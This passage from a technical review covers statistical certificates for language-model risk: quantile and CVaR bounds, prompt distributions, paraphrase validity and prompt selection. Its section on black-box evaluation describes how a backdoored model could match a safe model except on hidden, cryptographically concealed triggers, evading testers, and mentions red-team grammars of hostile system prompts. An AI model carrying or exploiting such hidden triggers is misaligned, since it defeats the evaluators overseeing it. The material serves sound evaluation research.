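| 99% | 299 | 14,979 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | about 1.5 million |

DKW is weak in the tail because its margin is the same everywhere, while the typical error in Fₙ shrinks there. The standard deviation of Fₙ(x) is √(F(x)(1 − F(x))/n). For n = 1,000, this is 0.016 at the median and 0.003 at the 99% quantile, so a margin of 0.039 is about two and a half standard deviations at the median and twelve at the 99% quantile.

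The Berk-Jones bound uses a margin that varies with a loss's rank in the sample. If we sort n draws from a continuous loss distribution, F at the i-th smallest loss follows a beta distribution with parameters i and n − i + 1, whatever F is. This distribution is narrow when i is near 1 or n. The method takes the same low quantile of each of the n beta distributions as a lower limit on F, chosen so that all n limits hold together with probability 1 − δ. Because the distributions near the top are narrow, the method gives tight limits there, where DKW gives none.

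Berk-Jones bounds every quantile up to a level somewhere between 99.0% and 99.7%, and all of its limits hold at once. The lower figure comes from giving each of the 1,000 limits an equal share of the 5%, which is more cautious than necessary. The upper figure is the highest quantile that the largest loss alone can bound, and no method can go beyond it.

### From the distribution to CVaR

Quantile Risk Control, the framework that Snell and colleagues proposed, turns a lower bound on F into upper bounds on quantiles, means and CVaR. It has four steps:

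1. Sort the n losses from smallest to largest.
2. Choose a method, such as Kolmogorov-Smirnov or Berk-Jones, and compute the limits b₁ to bₙ. These depend only on n, δ and the method, so an evaluator can tabulate them before collecting any data.
3. Draw a staircase G that is zero below the smallest loss, rises to bᵢ at the i-th smallest, and stays at bₙ from the largest sampled loss up to the maximum possible loss, where it jumps to 1.
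4. Read the quantiles off the staircase and average them with whatever weights the quantity requires. CVaR for the worst 10% uses equal weights on the quantiles above 90% and none below.

Step 4 works because a lower curve has higher quantiles. Suppose F is at least G everywhere, and let x be the p-quantile of G. Then F(x) ≥ G(x) ≥ p, so at least a share p of the population has a loss of at most x, and the p-quantile of F cannot exceed x. The same argument applies to every p, and so to any average of quantiles with non-negative weights. All these bounds hold at once unless F falls below G somewhere, which has probability at most δ, so the evaluator can choose the quantile or the average after seeing the data.

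The clinic can try this on its 20 losses, using DKW for simplicity. The margin is 0.27.

| Quantity | In the sample | Upper bound, δ = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% quantile | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 70% quantile | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| 95% quantile | 0.60 | 1 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 0.75 | 1 |

The bound on the median is useful. The last two bounds are trivial because no loss can exceed 1. With only 20 draws, no distribution-free method can give a nontrivial bound on the 95% quantile at this failure level.

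Snell and colleagues compared methods on a model that lists the objects in photographs. They used 500 photographs to compute the bounds and repeated the experiment 1,000 times. The average loss over the worst 10% of photographs was about 0.21. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov bound on this loss was 0.971, the Berk-Jones bound was 0.453, and a version of Berk-Jones restricted to the tail gave 0.419. The experiment chose among 500 settings of the model, so each setting received only 1/500 of the failure level. This widens the Kolmogorov-Smirnov margin to about 0.096, so the bound has to count nearly all of the worst 10% as a loss of 1.

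A bound that covers every quantity at once, such as Berk-Jones, is looser than one designed for a single quantity. For the 90% quantile, Berk-Jones gave 0.179 and a bound designed for that quantile gave 0.166. The difference was larger for the mean, where Berk-Jones gave 0.088 and the best specialised method gave 0.055, against an actual mean of 0.048.

Snell and colleagues also counted how often the bounds failed on two other data sets with one fixed setting of the model. With the Berk-Jones variants, the true curve fell below the staircase in 2% to 4.3% of trials, close to the permitted 5%. The resulting guarantees on the loss failed in at most 0.5% of trials, because a dip somewhere along the curve rarely pushes an average over many quantiles past its bound.

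A random sample can't rule out rare high losses, which limits what it can prove about CVaR. Suppose the clinic tests 1,000 queries and every summary is perfect, with a loss of 0. The best available upper bound on the share of bad summaries is 0.30%, so up to 0.30% of traffic could still have a loss of 1. That is nearly a third of the worst 1%, so the bound on CVaR, the average loss over that 1%, is about 0.30.

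A better method cannot lower this figure. If slightly less than 0.30% of queries have a loss of 1 and the rest have a loss of 0, the average loss over the worst 1% is just under 0.30, and a random sample of 1,000 queries has slightly more than a 5% chance of containing no bad query. A method that reported a bound of, say, 0.2 after 1,000 perfect summaries would therefore be wrong more often than its 5% failure level permits. Lowering the bound to 0.05 would take about 6,000 perfect summaries in a row.

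The calculation also needs a maximum possible loss to assign to the unproved share. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) derives a similar DKW bound on CVaR for robots, which includes a known upper limit on the loss. If the clinic measured harm in money and the damages from one bad summary had no ceiling, there would be no finite distribution-free bound on the mean or on CVaR. Quantile bounds would still hold, because they don't depend on how large the losses beyond them are.

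### Why no sample bounds the true worst case

Suppose someone has a method that uses n sampled losses to compute an upper limit on the loss of every prompt in the population. They claim that, for any population, the limit is wrong with probability at most δ.

Suppose we first apply the method to a harmless population in which no loss exceeds 0.2. We then add a single prompt with a loss of 1 and a tiny probability p, scaling down the other prompts' probabilities so that the total remains 1. The true worst case is now 1, so the method must return 1 with probability at least 1 − δ.

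A sample of n draws misses the new prompt with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at least 1 − np. For 1,000 draws and a one-in-a-million prompt, the probability of a miss is 99.9%. A sample that misses the prompt looks exactly like a sample from the harmless population, so the method must return the same answer for both. It must therefore return 1 on the harmless population with probability at least 1 − δ − np. Since p can be as small as we like, that probability is at least 1 − δ.

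A valid method must therefore return the useless limit 1 at least 95% of the time, even when no prompt in the population has a loss above 0.2. Looking at the data doesn't help, since a method that ignores the sample and returns 1 with probability 95% and 0 otherwise meets the same guarantee. A larger sample doesn't help either, because the prompt added to the population can always be made rarer.

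The argument assumes that some prompts remain untested, that nothing connects their losses to those of the tested prompts, and that the evaluator sees only the model's replies. Dropping any one of these assumptions makes some progress possible.

An evaluator can avoid the first condition by testing every prompt on a finite list, as the clinic could with its 100 templates, but the number of prompts grows quickly. A template with ten places where the writer can choose among five synonyms has 9,765,625 wordings, and testing them all doesn't cover a wording with an eleventh change.

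If the loss is assumed to be smooth, results on tested prompts can bound the loss on untested ones. Suppose the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance between prompts, and every prompt is within distance r of a tested one. Then the worst loss is at most the largest tested loss plus Lr. Control engineers can sometimes justify this assumption, since a slightly heavier aircraft flies much like the original. But in ten dimensions, testing a grid with only ten points per side takes ten billion tests. Language also has no obvious measure of distance for which L is small. Adding "not" to a question about a drug is a tiny edit, but it should reverse the answer. The effect of typos on otherwise strong models is further evidence against smoothness.

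Evaluators with access to a model's internals can sometimes replace sampling with calculation. The method of Nazeri and colleagues uses the probabilities that a model assigns to each successive piece of text. Multiplying them along a reply gives the exact probability of that reply, and adding up the probabilities of the harmful replies found gives a lower bound on the chance of harm on a single prompt. To find such replies efficiently, the method steers generation along a direction in the model's internal representation that separates harmful from harmless text. If the steering works badly, the search finds fewer harmful replies, but the bound still holds with certainty. An upper bound would require exploring almost every possible reply. Nazeri and colleagues note that existing formal verification techniques don't readily apply to language models, because the inputs and outputs are so large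 and generation is random.

### Hidden triggers and the limits of black-box evaluation

In a black-box evaluation, the evaluator sees only the model's outputs. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) extends the rare-prompt argument to a case where the bad prompts are rare in testing but common in use.

In this setting, a model's outputs are identical to those of a safe model except on a set of trigger inputs, where they are completely different. Let t be the highest probability of a trigger in the test distribution, and u the lowest probability of a trigger in the deployment distribution (Srivastava writes ε and δ). Let L be the difference between the average loss on triggers and the average loss on other inputs. The evaluator sends n queries and must estimate the model's average loss in deployment.

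Take a safe model and an unsafe one. With probability at least (1 − t)ⁿ, none of n random test queries is a trigger, and the evaluator then sees the same outputs from both models and must give the same estimate. Yet their true average losses in use differ by at least uL, so the estimate is far off for at least one of them. Srivastava proves that, whatever estimator the evaluator uses, its expected error on one of the two models is at least

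(uL/4)(1 − t)ⁿ.

For the clinic, the trigger might be the name of a rarely prescribed drug that the model always leaves out of its summaries. Suppose one test query in 10,000 mentions the drug, but after a recall half of all patients ask about it. If L is 0.8, the average losses of the safe and unsafe models differ by 0.4 during the recall. After 1,000 test queries, the formula gives an expected error of at least 0.09.

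This is consistent with the earlier theorems. A sample of 1,000 clean test queries proves, at δ = 5%, that bad queries make up at most 0.30% of the test distribution. The clinic errs by applying that result to a different distribution. If t and u were both one in 10,000, the two models' average losses would differ by only 0.00008.

Srivastava also calculates that a random search takes 1/t queries on average to find a trigger with frequency t. If the trigger's frequency is one in 1,000, the evaluator needs about 3,000 queries for a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. Bounding the 99.9% quantile takes the same number of queries, because the sample-size formula is the same.

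Srivastava shows that, in the worst case, an evaluator cannot reliably find the triggers even by choosing each query based on earlier replies. The proof scatters the triggers over the inputs with a random function, so every new query has probability t of being a trigger, however the evaluator chose it. The expected error is then at least (tL/4)(1 − nt). With the clinic's numbers this bound is only about 0.00002, because scattered triggers are, on average, as rare in use as in testing, so the result establishes little about average harm.

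Srivastava uses cryptography to make triggers that are common in use but almost impossible to find. The construction relies on a trapdoor function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. An input is a trigger if its first half is the function's output for its second half. Whoever holds the key can make every input in use a trigger, while an evaluator without it has almost no chance of finding one. The evaluator must be unable to compute the function, since otherwise they could choose any second half and compute the matching first half. Srivastava acknowledges that the result fails if the function is public. The result also depends on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions.

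The paper's proposed solution is a probe, a classifier that reads the model's internal state and flags triggers. If the probe catches 90% of triggers and correctly passes 90% of other inputs, the paper's formula requires about 62,000 samples from testing and another 62,000 from use to estimate the average loss within 0.05, at a failure level of 5%. An evaluator who could measure losses on inputs from use could reach the same precision by averaging the losses on only 738 inputs.

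The formula is also unreliable because the paper's correction for the probe's mistakes doesn't always work. Suppose 1% of inputs are triggers with a loss of 1 and the rest have a loss of 0. With the probe just described, the corrected estimate of the loss on triggers averages 0.09 instead of 1.

The theorems don't establish how much of this applies to real models, which is an empirical question. Srivastava states that they concern worst-case constructions and don't imply that ordinary trained models have hidden triggers. Researchers have deliberately trained language models with backdoors, so models of roughly this kind can exist. A model with an accidental weakness is less likely to match a safe model's outputs on all other prompts, as the theorems assume. If it drops one drug name, it probably mishandles similar names too, and those errors would give the evaluator a clue.

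The theorems also assume that the evaluator has no idea what the trigger might be. An evaluator who has thought of a possible weakness can test for it directly. One of Srivastava's motivating examples is a self-driving car that developers tested mostly in dry weather and sold to someone in a snowy region. Snow is rare in that test set, but it is an obvious condition to check, and the developers could test more in it. The clinic could likewise write a few hundred queries about rarely prescribed drugs instead of waiting for them to turn up in a random sample.

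## Certificates for a prompt distribution that has been specified

Suppose the clinic asks a language model to reword one patient's question many times and measures the loss on each version. A blunt rewording ("Ibuprofen. Safe?") always leads to a useless summary, with a loss of 1, and every other wording leads to a perfect summary, with a loss of 0. One paraphrasing model writes the blunt version 1% of the time, and another writes it 10%.

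| Quantity | Blunt wording 1% of the time | Blunt wording 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 95% quantile | 0 | 1 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 0.20 | 1 |
| True worst case | 1 | 1 |

Both columns use the same model and the same set of possible wordings. Only the probabilities of the wordings differ, yet the 95% quantile changes from the best possible value to the worst. Testing more paraphrases would make the clinic more certain of each quantile but would not bring the two closer. A quantile therefore has no meaning until the evaluator specifies the prompt distribution.

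Adding harmless wordings can change a quantile too. Suppose ten wordings on a list of 100 fail and all 100 have equal weight, so the 95% quantile is 1. If the developer adds 150 polite variants that all succeed, the failures make up only 4% of the list and the quantile drops to 0, while the worst case is still 1. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) includes a lemma that extending a declared list of rewordings can only weaken a worst-case guarantee. The lemma concerns how far a rewording moves a text's numerical representation, but the same reasoning applies to any maximum. It does not apply to quantiles, so a developer can improve a quantile by padding the list.

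### Four ways to specify the prompts

| Universe | Can the evaluator compute the true worst case? | Where do the probabilities come from? |
|---|---|---|
| Finite list of templates | Yes, by testing every template on every stored query, if replies are repeatable | The evaluator, who usually gives each template equal weight |
| Grammar of formats | Only if it generates few enough prompts to test | The grammar's author, who sets the probability of each choice |
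| Paraphrasing model with a fixed instruction | No | The paraphrasing model, its instruction and its settings |
| Logged traffic | Only for the stored queries | The users who wrote the queries |

Equal weights on a finite list of prompts still reflect how the list was made. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, used three methods to have GPT-3.5-Turbo write instruction templates for 25 tasks. Ten of the tasks came from LMentry, a set of simple language exercises such as writing a word without a given letter. Of the 2,186 LMentry templates that passed a human check, 1,234 came from a method in which the model first describes the task and then writes instructions for it. Equal weights therefore give that method 56% of the total weight.

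A grammar specifies a set of choices, such as punctuation or optional sentences, and the probability of each. These choices can affect accuracy. Faghih and colleagues cite earlier work in which formatting changes that preserved a prompt's meaning shifted accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh et al., 2025) uses a grammar to generate system prompts that push a model to misbehave. Each prompt starts with a persona, a short paragraph that makes the request look legitimate. After every sentence of the persona, the generator inserts each of 20 to 32 extra instructions with a probability of 0.05. A persona of five sentences with 20 extra instructions has 100 possible insertions and so about 10³⁰ combinations, even before counting different orders. On average the generator makes five insertions, and it leaves the persona untouched only 0.6% of the time. With a probability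 of 0.01, it would leave the persona untouched 37% of the time.

An evaluator who uses a paraphrasing model writes the instruction but doesn't directly control the probabilities of the paraphrases. Lunardi and colleagues instructed their model to preserve the meaning and avoid negations. This discourages rewordings like "Which of these should I not take together?", which a worried patient might well write. The model also refused to paraphrase 31 questions, typically because of explicit language, and they excluded those questions from the study.

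Logged traffic avoids these artificial weights, but few researchers have access to it because, as Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) note in *Say It Another Way*, privacy restricts access to user data. They argue that unrestricted paraphrasing doesn't match the mix of wordings real users produce and may under-represent some groups. They instead generate five named kinds of change: prepositions, synonyms, active or passive voice, formal style, and African American English. Readers can then see which kinds an audit covered, though not how common each kind is among users.

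### When a rewording changes the task

Defining a set of prompts as "wordings that mean the same" requires a test for sameness of meaning. In Mizrahi and colleagues' study, a human annotator accepted 90% of 2,429 templates for LMentry and 84% of 2,615 for BIG-bench Hard, a set of more difficult tasks. Invalid paraphrases make a search for the worst wording unreliable. If 10% of paraphrases are invalid, a sample of 50 contains at least one invalid paraphrase with probability 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%. For a 95% chance that all 50 are valid, the error rate can be at most about one in a thousand.

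An invalid paraphrase is also likely to score lowest, because a model that follows the altered instruction gives the wrong answer to the original one. The "worst paraphrase" may therefore specify a different task.

Mizrahi and colleagues found that removing invalid templates barely changed how models ranked by their best or average scores, and concluded that manual checking may be unnecessary. They didn't test the worst score, and the conclusion probably doesn't extend to it, because an instruction for the wrong task can easily produce a model's worst score but will seldom produce its best.

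Certified bounds on a quantile are more robust. Suppose a share c of all paraphrases are invalid, and a certificate proves that at most a share r of all paraphrases have a loss above 0.4. Even if every loss above 0.4 comes from a valid paraphrase, at most r/(1 − c) of the valid paraphrases have such a loss. With r at 5% and c at 10%, that is 5.6%, so the certificate remains useful. But the clinic may be unable to obtain one, because if all the invalid paraphrases have a loss of 1, the 95% quantile is 1 however well the model does on the valid ones.

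It is sometimes unclear whether two prompts have the same meaning. When a second annotator checked 375 of Mizrahi and colleagues' templates, the two annotators agreed on 95% of the LMentry templates and 92% of the BIG-bench Hard templates. Much of this agreement could be due to chance, since two annotators who accept nearly everything will usually agree. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.77 for LMentry and only 0.49 for BIG-bench Hard.

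Some disagreements are about what the task requires. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) gives the example of a question about which two terms describe weather. A paraphrase changed the answer option "wind direction and amount of erosion" to "how much erosion occurs and which way the wind blows". The content is the same, but both annotators objected because the question called for two terms.

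*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) asked three annotators whether the two prompts in each pair required the same task. It also reports an average similarity of 0.93 between the prompts' numerical representations, above a common threshold of 0.80. Such scores are weaker evidence than the annotators' judgments, because replacing one drug name or dose can change the task while leaving the sentence almost identical.

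The error rate also depends on the paraphrasing model. In a manual check of 50 paraphrases from each of three models, *InfiniteScienceGym* (2026) judged 96% of those from GPT-OSS 20B equivalent to the original question, compared with 78% for Qwen3 4B and 62% for Gemma 3 27B. Even for GPT-OSS 20B, with two failures in 50, the true error rate could be as high as 12% (Clopper-Pearson upper bound, 95% confidence).

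Invalid paraphrases matter more for strict accuracy, which requires a correct answer to every phrasing of a question. Human annotators agreed that 92% to 98% of Faghih and colleagues' paraphrases, depending on the benchmark, asked exactly the same thing as the original. If errors fall independently and each question has eight paraphrases, 15% to 49% of questions have at least one paraphrase that changes the meaning. The correct answer may still be the same, and Faghih and colleagues report that stricter checks left their conclusions unchanged. Invalid paraphrases are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap between average and strict accuracy, but they could explain some of it.

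### What filtering does to the distribution

Evaluators usually filter out doubtful paraphrases automatically, which changes the probabilities of the paraphrases that remain. Suppose the clinic uses the second paraphrasing model, which writes the blunt version 10% of the time, and adds a filter that tends to reject changes of tone, accepting 30% of blunt paraphrases and 90% of the others. Of 1,000 paraphrases, 30 blunt ones and 810 others survive, so blunt ones are now 3.6% of those that remain. The 95% quantile falls from 1 to 0, although patients who write bluntly still get useless summaries.

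Filters can also raise the failure rate. Faghih and colleagues discard paraphrases that share too many words with the original, which may be the most likely to get the same answer. They describe their validated paraphrases as a conservative lower bound on the variety of real wording. Even if real wording is more varied, failures could be less common among real users than among these paraphrases.

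A filter can accept few bad paraphrases while rejecting many good ones. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a paper on learning from paraphrased text, filtered paraphrases with GPT-4o-mini and checked its decisions with GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini rejected only about 1% to 2% of the paraphrases the filter had accepted, but the filter's false-rejection rate was 8% to 9% on one collection of texts and 36% to 52% on another. A certificate based on the second collection would cover only the valid paraphrases that GPT-4o-mini accepted.

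Chataigner and colleagues compared their automatic filters with human annotations of 4,452 paraphrases. The annotators checked meaning, realism and obedience to the rewriting instruction. Of the paraphrases that the filters accepted, the annotators also accepted 93% of those in formal style, 67% of those using synonyms and 43% of those that changed between active and passive voice. If no version of a sentence passes the filters, the procedure keeps the original wording. An audit may therefore appear to test rewordings of every sentence when it repeats the originals of those that are hard to reword.

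Paraphrase filters are least reliable when someone searches for the worst wording. *SPARTA* (2025) searches for rewordings that make image-segmentation models fail. Its researchers annotated 310 pairs of original and reworded prompts and found that their automatic paraphrase checker had low precision, with most of its errors among the pairs it had given the highest score. A search for prompts on which the model scores poorly tends to pick out a filter's mistakes, which a random sample would include only at their usual rate, because changing the task is an easy way to lower the model's score. Evaluators who report a worst case found by search should have people check that prompt.

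### Writing the distribution as a program

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain et al., 2025) introduces a programming language for specifying prompt distributions. A program sets the number of samples, the failure level and the statistical method, then gives the steps for drawing one prompt, sending it to the model and judging the reply.

Lumos draws prompts from a graph, a set of items with links between them. In a medical example, the program picks a drug, then a disease the drug treats and another for which it is dangerous. It then uses a template to write a question asking which drug treats the first disease and is contraindicated for the second. The programmer sets the relative weight of each item, so anyone who reads the program can see the probabilities.

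Lumos gets independent draws by running the program repeatedly from the same starting state. Any outside tool, such as a judge model, must keep no memory between runs and must not change during the test. If a provider updates the judge partway through, the guarantee no longer holds. Lumos can't verify that a tool does its job. If the program calls a paraphrasing model, for instance, Lumos checks only that the output is text, so an invalid paraphrase becomes part of the certified distribution.

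Chaudhary and colleagues tested two small models that answer questions about images, both now well behind current ones. A driving simulator produced 200 scenes for each combination of task and weather. These are some of the 95% Clopper-Pearson intervals for the share of correct answers:

| Task | Model | Clear noon | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right turn | Qwen2-VL-7B | 78–88% | 3–10% |
| Right turn | Llava-1.5-7B | 89–96% | 50–62% |
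| Braking | Qwen2-VL-7B | 49–61% | 79–90% |
| Braking | Llava-1.5-7B | 19–30% | 58–71% |

Rain made both models worse at the right-turn task and better at the braking task, perhaps because it made their answers more cautious. The certificate for Qwen2-VL on right turns in rain means that, with 95% confidence, the model correctly answers "yes" to "Is a right turn possible?" on 3% to 10% of the rainy scenes that this program generates.

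The road is clear in every one of these scenes, so each error is a refusal to make a possible turn. Chaudhary and colleagues describe the responses as unsafe, but the errors don't show the model making dangerous turns in the rain. A model that always answered "yes" would score 100%, because the test includes no blocked turns.

Separate certificates for each kind of weather are more useful than one for a mixture, because readers can apply their own weights. In a city where one scene in ten is rainy, the lower limit for Qwen2-VL on right turns is 0.9 × 78% + 0.1 × 3%, or 70.5%, and the upper limit is 80.2%. Each interval can fail with probability 5%, so both hold with at least 90% confidence. If half the scenes were rainy, the limits would be 40.5% and 49%. The clinic could likewise certify blunt and polite questions separately, and would not have to guess in advance how many patients are blunt.

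### Guarantees over replies and guarantees over prompts

When a model chooses its words at random, an evaluator has to specify two distributions, one over prompts and one over the possible replies to each prompt. Suppose two models both give harmful replies 11% of the time on average. The first has an 11% chance of harm on every prompt. The second always gives a harmful reply to 11% of prompts and never to the rest. An evaluator who samples one reply to each of 300 prompts should expect 33 harmful replies from either model, and can't distinguish the models from the counts alone. But if "risky" means a chance of harm above 10%, every prompt is risky for the first model and only 11% are risky for the second.

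The method of Nazeri and colleagues covers only the replies to one prompt. In one experiment, they asked Llama 3.2 3B for the best ways to rob a bank, using a temperature of 0.4 and sampling each token from the ten most likely options. By searching through possible replies, they proved that the probability of a harmful reply is at least 0.0000013. Ordinary sampling with the same computing budget found no harmful reply and gave a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval of 0 to 0.10 for that probability.

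The first figure is a lower bound on the probability of a harmful reply, not an estimate that harm occurs about once in a million replies. The bound depends on the classifier that decides what counts as harmful, and the two results together are compatible with a true probability of 5%. Nazeri and colleagues leave prompt distributions to future work.

BEAVER computes lower and upper bounds on the chance of harm for each prompt in a sample, then combines the results. For each prompt, it builds a tree of possible replies, always extending the most probable unfinished one. When a reply is complete, an automatic checker marks it as acceptable or a violation. The total probability of the acceptable replies found so far is a lower bound on the chance of an acceptable reply, and 1 minus the total probability of the violations found is an upper bound.

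In a toy example, the user asks for a command that lists files. After computing the model's next-word probabilities eight times, BEAVER has found acceptable commands with a total probability of 0.58 and an unacceptable command, which deletes files, with a probability of 0.09. The chance of an acceptable reply is therefore between 0.58 and 0.91, because the replies that make up the remaining 0.33 may or may not be acceptable.

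Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if BEAVER proves that the chance of a violation is above 10%, and safe if it proves that the chance is at most 10%. Otherwise the prompt is "open". They tested five open-weight models on three tasks: revealing email addresses from the Enron archive, writing insecure code and continuing toxic text. For each task they used their grammar to generate a finite universe of 4,096 to 10,000 prompts, gave every prompt equal weight and drew 300 at random. These are the 95% Clopper-Pearson intervals for the share of prompts that BEAVER would classify as risky:

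| Model | Email addresses | Insecure code | Toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2–56.8% | 29.0–40.0% | 13.8–22.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.6–54.1% | 33.4–44.8% | 90.3–96.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48.2–59.7% | 34.4–45.8% | 83.0–90.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 46.5–58.1% | 27.1–37.9% | 25.8–36.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 44.5–56.1% | 45.9–57.4% | 89.5–95.6% |

The insecure-code certificate for Qwen3-4B covers replies of at most 32 tokens (short pieces of text), sampled at temperature 1. It means, with at least 95% confidence, that for at least 29.0% of the 4,096 prompts, the model has more than a 10% chance of writing code that the checker flags. The 29.0% is a share of prompts, not the share of the model's code that is insecure.

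BEAVER left 143 of the 300 prompts open, and the calculation counts these as not risky. The upper end of the interval, 40.0%, therefore limits the share of prompts that BEAVER would classify as risky, not the share that are risky. An upper limit on the true share has to start from the 54 prompts that BEAVER proved safe. By the same Clopper-Pearson calculation, 54 out of 300 implies that at least 13.8% of the universe is safe, so up to 86.2% could be risky. With 95% confidence, the true share of risky prompts is between 29.0% and 86.2%, a much wider range than the table suggests.

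On the email task, BEAVER left no prompts undecided for Qwen3-4B, so both ends of the interval hold for the true share. The 10% threshold also matters little there, because on the 153 prompts that were not safe, the model must reveal a listed address about 85% of the time or more, on average. This follows from the average chance of an acceptable reply, which was at most 0.517 over all 300 prompts, and from the chance on each of the 147 safe prompts, which was at least 0.9.

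All these results concern hostile prompts. The universe for insecure code contains 32 programming requests, each combined with 128 hostile system prompts. The 300 draws are independent samples from that universe, so the certificate is valid for it. If the clinic wanted to know about new programming requests, it would have at most 32 independent cases. The results don't cover ordinary users, who don't write hostile system prompts.

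Wadhwa and colleagues use sampling because prompt distributions are typically too large to test in full, but the ones they built are small enough. At the average speeds they report, verifying every prompt would take about one to six hours per model for each task, and the only remaining uncertainty would come from open prompts.

Chaudhary and colleagues also used BEAVER inside Lumos to bound the average chance that a model keeps email addresses private. They wrote one program for each of ten requests and sampled 50 hostile system prompts per program. For Qwen3-4B, the lower and upper limits averaged 0.52 and 0.76, from which they conclude with 95% confidence that the model has at least a 24% chance of revealing an address. But the 95% applies to each program separately. Each upper limit can fail with probability 2.5%, so adding the ten failure probabilities, the simplest argument, guarantees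 the average upper limit with only 75% confidence, though the true confidence is probably much higher.

Sampling one reply per prompt, instead of using BEAVER, gave an interval of 0.94 to 0.99 for the chance of privacy. Both methods would estimate the same average if the replies came from the same distribution, since one random reply per prompt is enough to estimate a mean. But the sampled replies came from the model's default decoding settings, whereas BEAVER analysed the model's full range of possible replies. A certificate therefore needs to specify the decoding settings as well as the prompts.

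## Choosing a system prompt under a certified bound

The bounds so far apply to a system prompt that the clinic has already chosen. If it has 20 drafts and wants one that provably gives few bad summaries, it needs to compare them without invalidating the bound on the winner. Zollo and colleagues designed Prompt Risk Control for this problem, and they know of no earlier work that used distribution-free bounds to choose prompts. The method has four steps:

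1. List the candidate system prompts before looking at the calibration sample.
2. Run every candidate on the same random sample of queries and record the losses.
3. Compute an upper bound on the chosen risk for each candidate. The risk can be the mean loss, a quantile, CVaR or a measure of how unequal the losses are.
4. Keep the candidates whose bound lies below a limit α.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate on the final list has a true risk of at most α. Because this guarantee covers the whole list, the developer can pick any prompt on it, for example the one with the most helpful replies in the same calibration sample. The list can be empty.

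A candidate can include worked examples as well as instructions, so pairing each of five instructions with each of five examples gives 25 candidates. The method needs only the model's replies, so it works on models offered through an API, as long as the model and its settings stay the same after the test.

The guarantee covers a population of queries for each listed prompt, but not rewordings of that prompt. If the clinic certifies "Summarise this question for a doctor and keep all drug names" and later changes "keep" to "include", the new prompt has no certificate.

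### The cost of testing many candidates

Suppose all 20 drafts are slightly worse than the limit. With a failure level of 5%, the clinic could wrongly certify each one with probability up to 5%. If these errors were independent, at least one draft could pass up to 64% of the time. They aren't independent, because every draft answers the same queries, but the clinic doesn't know how much this lowers the risk.

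The Bonferroni correction gives each of the 20 drafts a failure level of δ/20, here 0.25%. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances, however the events are related, so the clinic certifies a bad draft with probability at most 20 × 0.25%, or 5%. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same correction for 20 candidate thresholds and notes that the guarantee still holds for whichever passing threshold is chosen later.

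For mean losses, Prompt Risk Control borrows its procedure from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*. They start by assuming that a candidate's true mean loss is above α, then compute a p-value from the sample. If the assumption is true, the p-value is at most u with probability no higher than u, for any u. They certify the candidate if its p-value is at most δ/N, where N is the number of candidates. For losses between 0 and 1 and a sample mean r below α, their p-value is the smaller of

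exp(−n·h(r, α)) and e · P(Bin(n, α) ≤ ⌈nr⌉),

where h(r, α) = r ln(r/α) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − α)), e is about 2.718, and Bin(n, α) is the number of failures in n independent trials that each fail with probability α. This is the Hoeffding-Bentkus bound.

| Calculation | One prompt (5%) | 20 prompts (0.25% each) |
|---|---|---|
| Draws needed for the largest loss to bound the 95% quantile | 59 | 117 |
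| Hoeffding margin on a mean, 500 queries | 0.055 | 0.077 |
| Upper bound on failure rate after no failures in 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.60% |

At δ = 5%, testing 20 candidates takes about twice as much data as testing one. The required sample grows with the logarithm of N/δ, where N is the number of candidates, so testing 400 would take about three times as much data as testing one. Each pair of a prompt and a loss counts as one test, so a clinic with 20 candidate prompts that also wants to limit rudeness has 40 tests. With Quantile Risk Control, several quantiles of the same loss still count as one test.

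The clinic could instead use some of its data to pick one prompt and the rest to test only that prompt. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) does this for a system that uses a proof checker to decide which answers to accept. It uses a single Clopper-Pearson check at the full failure level, and the chosen rule passed in 12 of 20 partitions of the data.

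If the clinic has 1,000 queries and uses half to pick one draft, the Hoeffding margin on the other half is 0.055. Testing all 20 drafts on all 1,000 queries with the correction gives the same margin, and the clinic can then choose any draft that passes. With more than 20 drafts, splitting the queries gives the smaller margin.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe fixed-sequence testing. The clinic ranks its drafts without using the calibration sample, tests them in order at the full 5% level, and stops at the first one that fails. It can certify a bad draft only if the first bad one in the sequence passes, which happens with probability at most 5%. The method suits thresholds that run from strict to lenient. Prompts have no such order, and the clinic certifies nothing if the top-ranked draft fails.

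### Experiments with fixed lists

Zollo and colleagues tested the method on three tasks with models that are now old. For code generation, they bounded the mean loss of a single prompt, so they needed no correction. CodeLlama-7B wrote ten programs for each exercise, and the loss was 0 if at least one passed all the tests and 1 otherwise. In each of 100 trials, they computed bounds from 500 random exercises and compared them with the average loss on the rest. The Hoeffding-Bentkus bound was closer to that average than the Hoeffding bound.

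If the model failed on 50 of 500 exercises, Hoeffding's inequality would give an upper bound of 15.5% on the failure rate, Hoeffding-Bentkus 13.2% and Clopper-Pearson 12.5%.

The chatbot experiment better shows why a developer might want such a bound. Zollo and colleagues compared 20 system prompts on 3,500 queries from a public data set about helpful and harmless replies. They wanted at least 92.5% of replies to have a toxicity score of 0.05 or less, with a failure level of 5%. They also scored helpfulness with a reward model trained to predict which replies people prefer.

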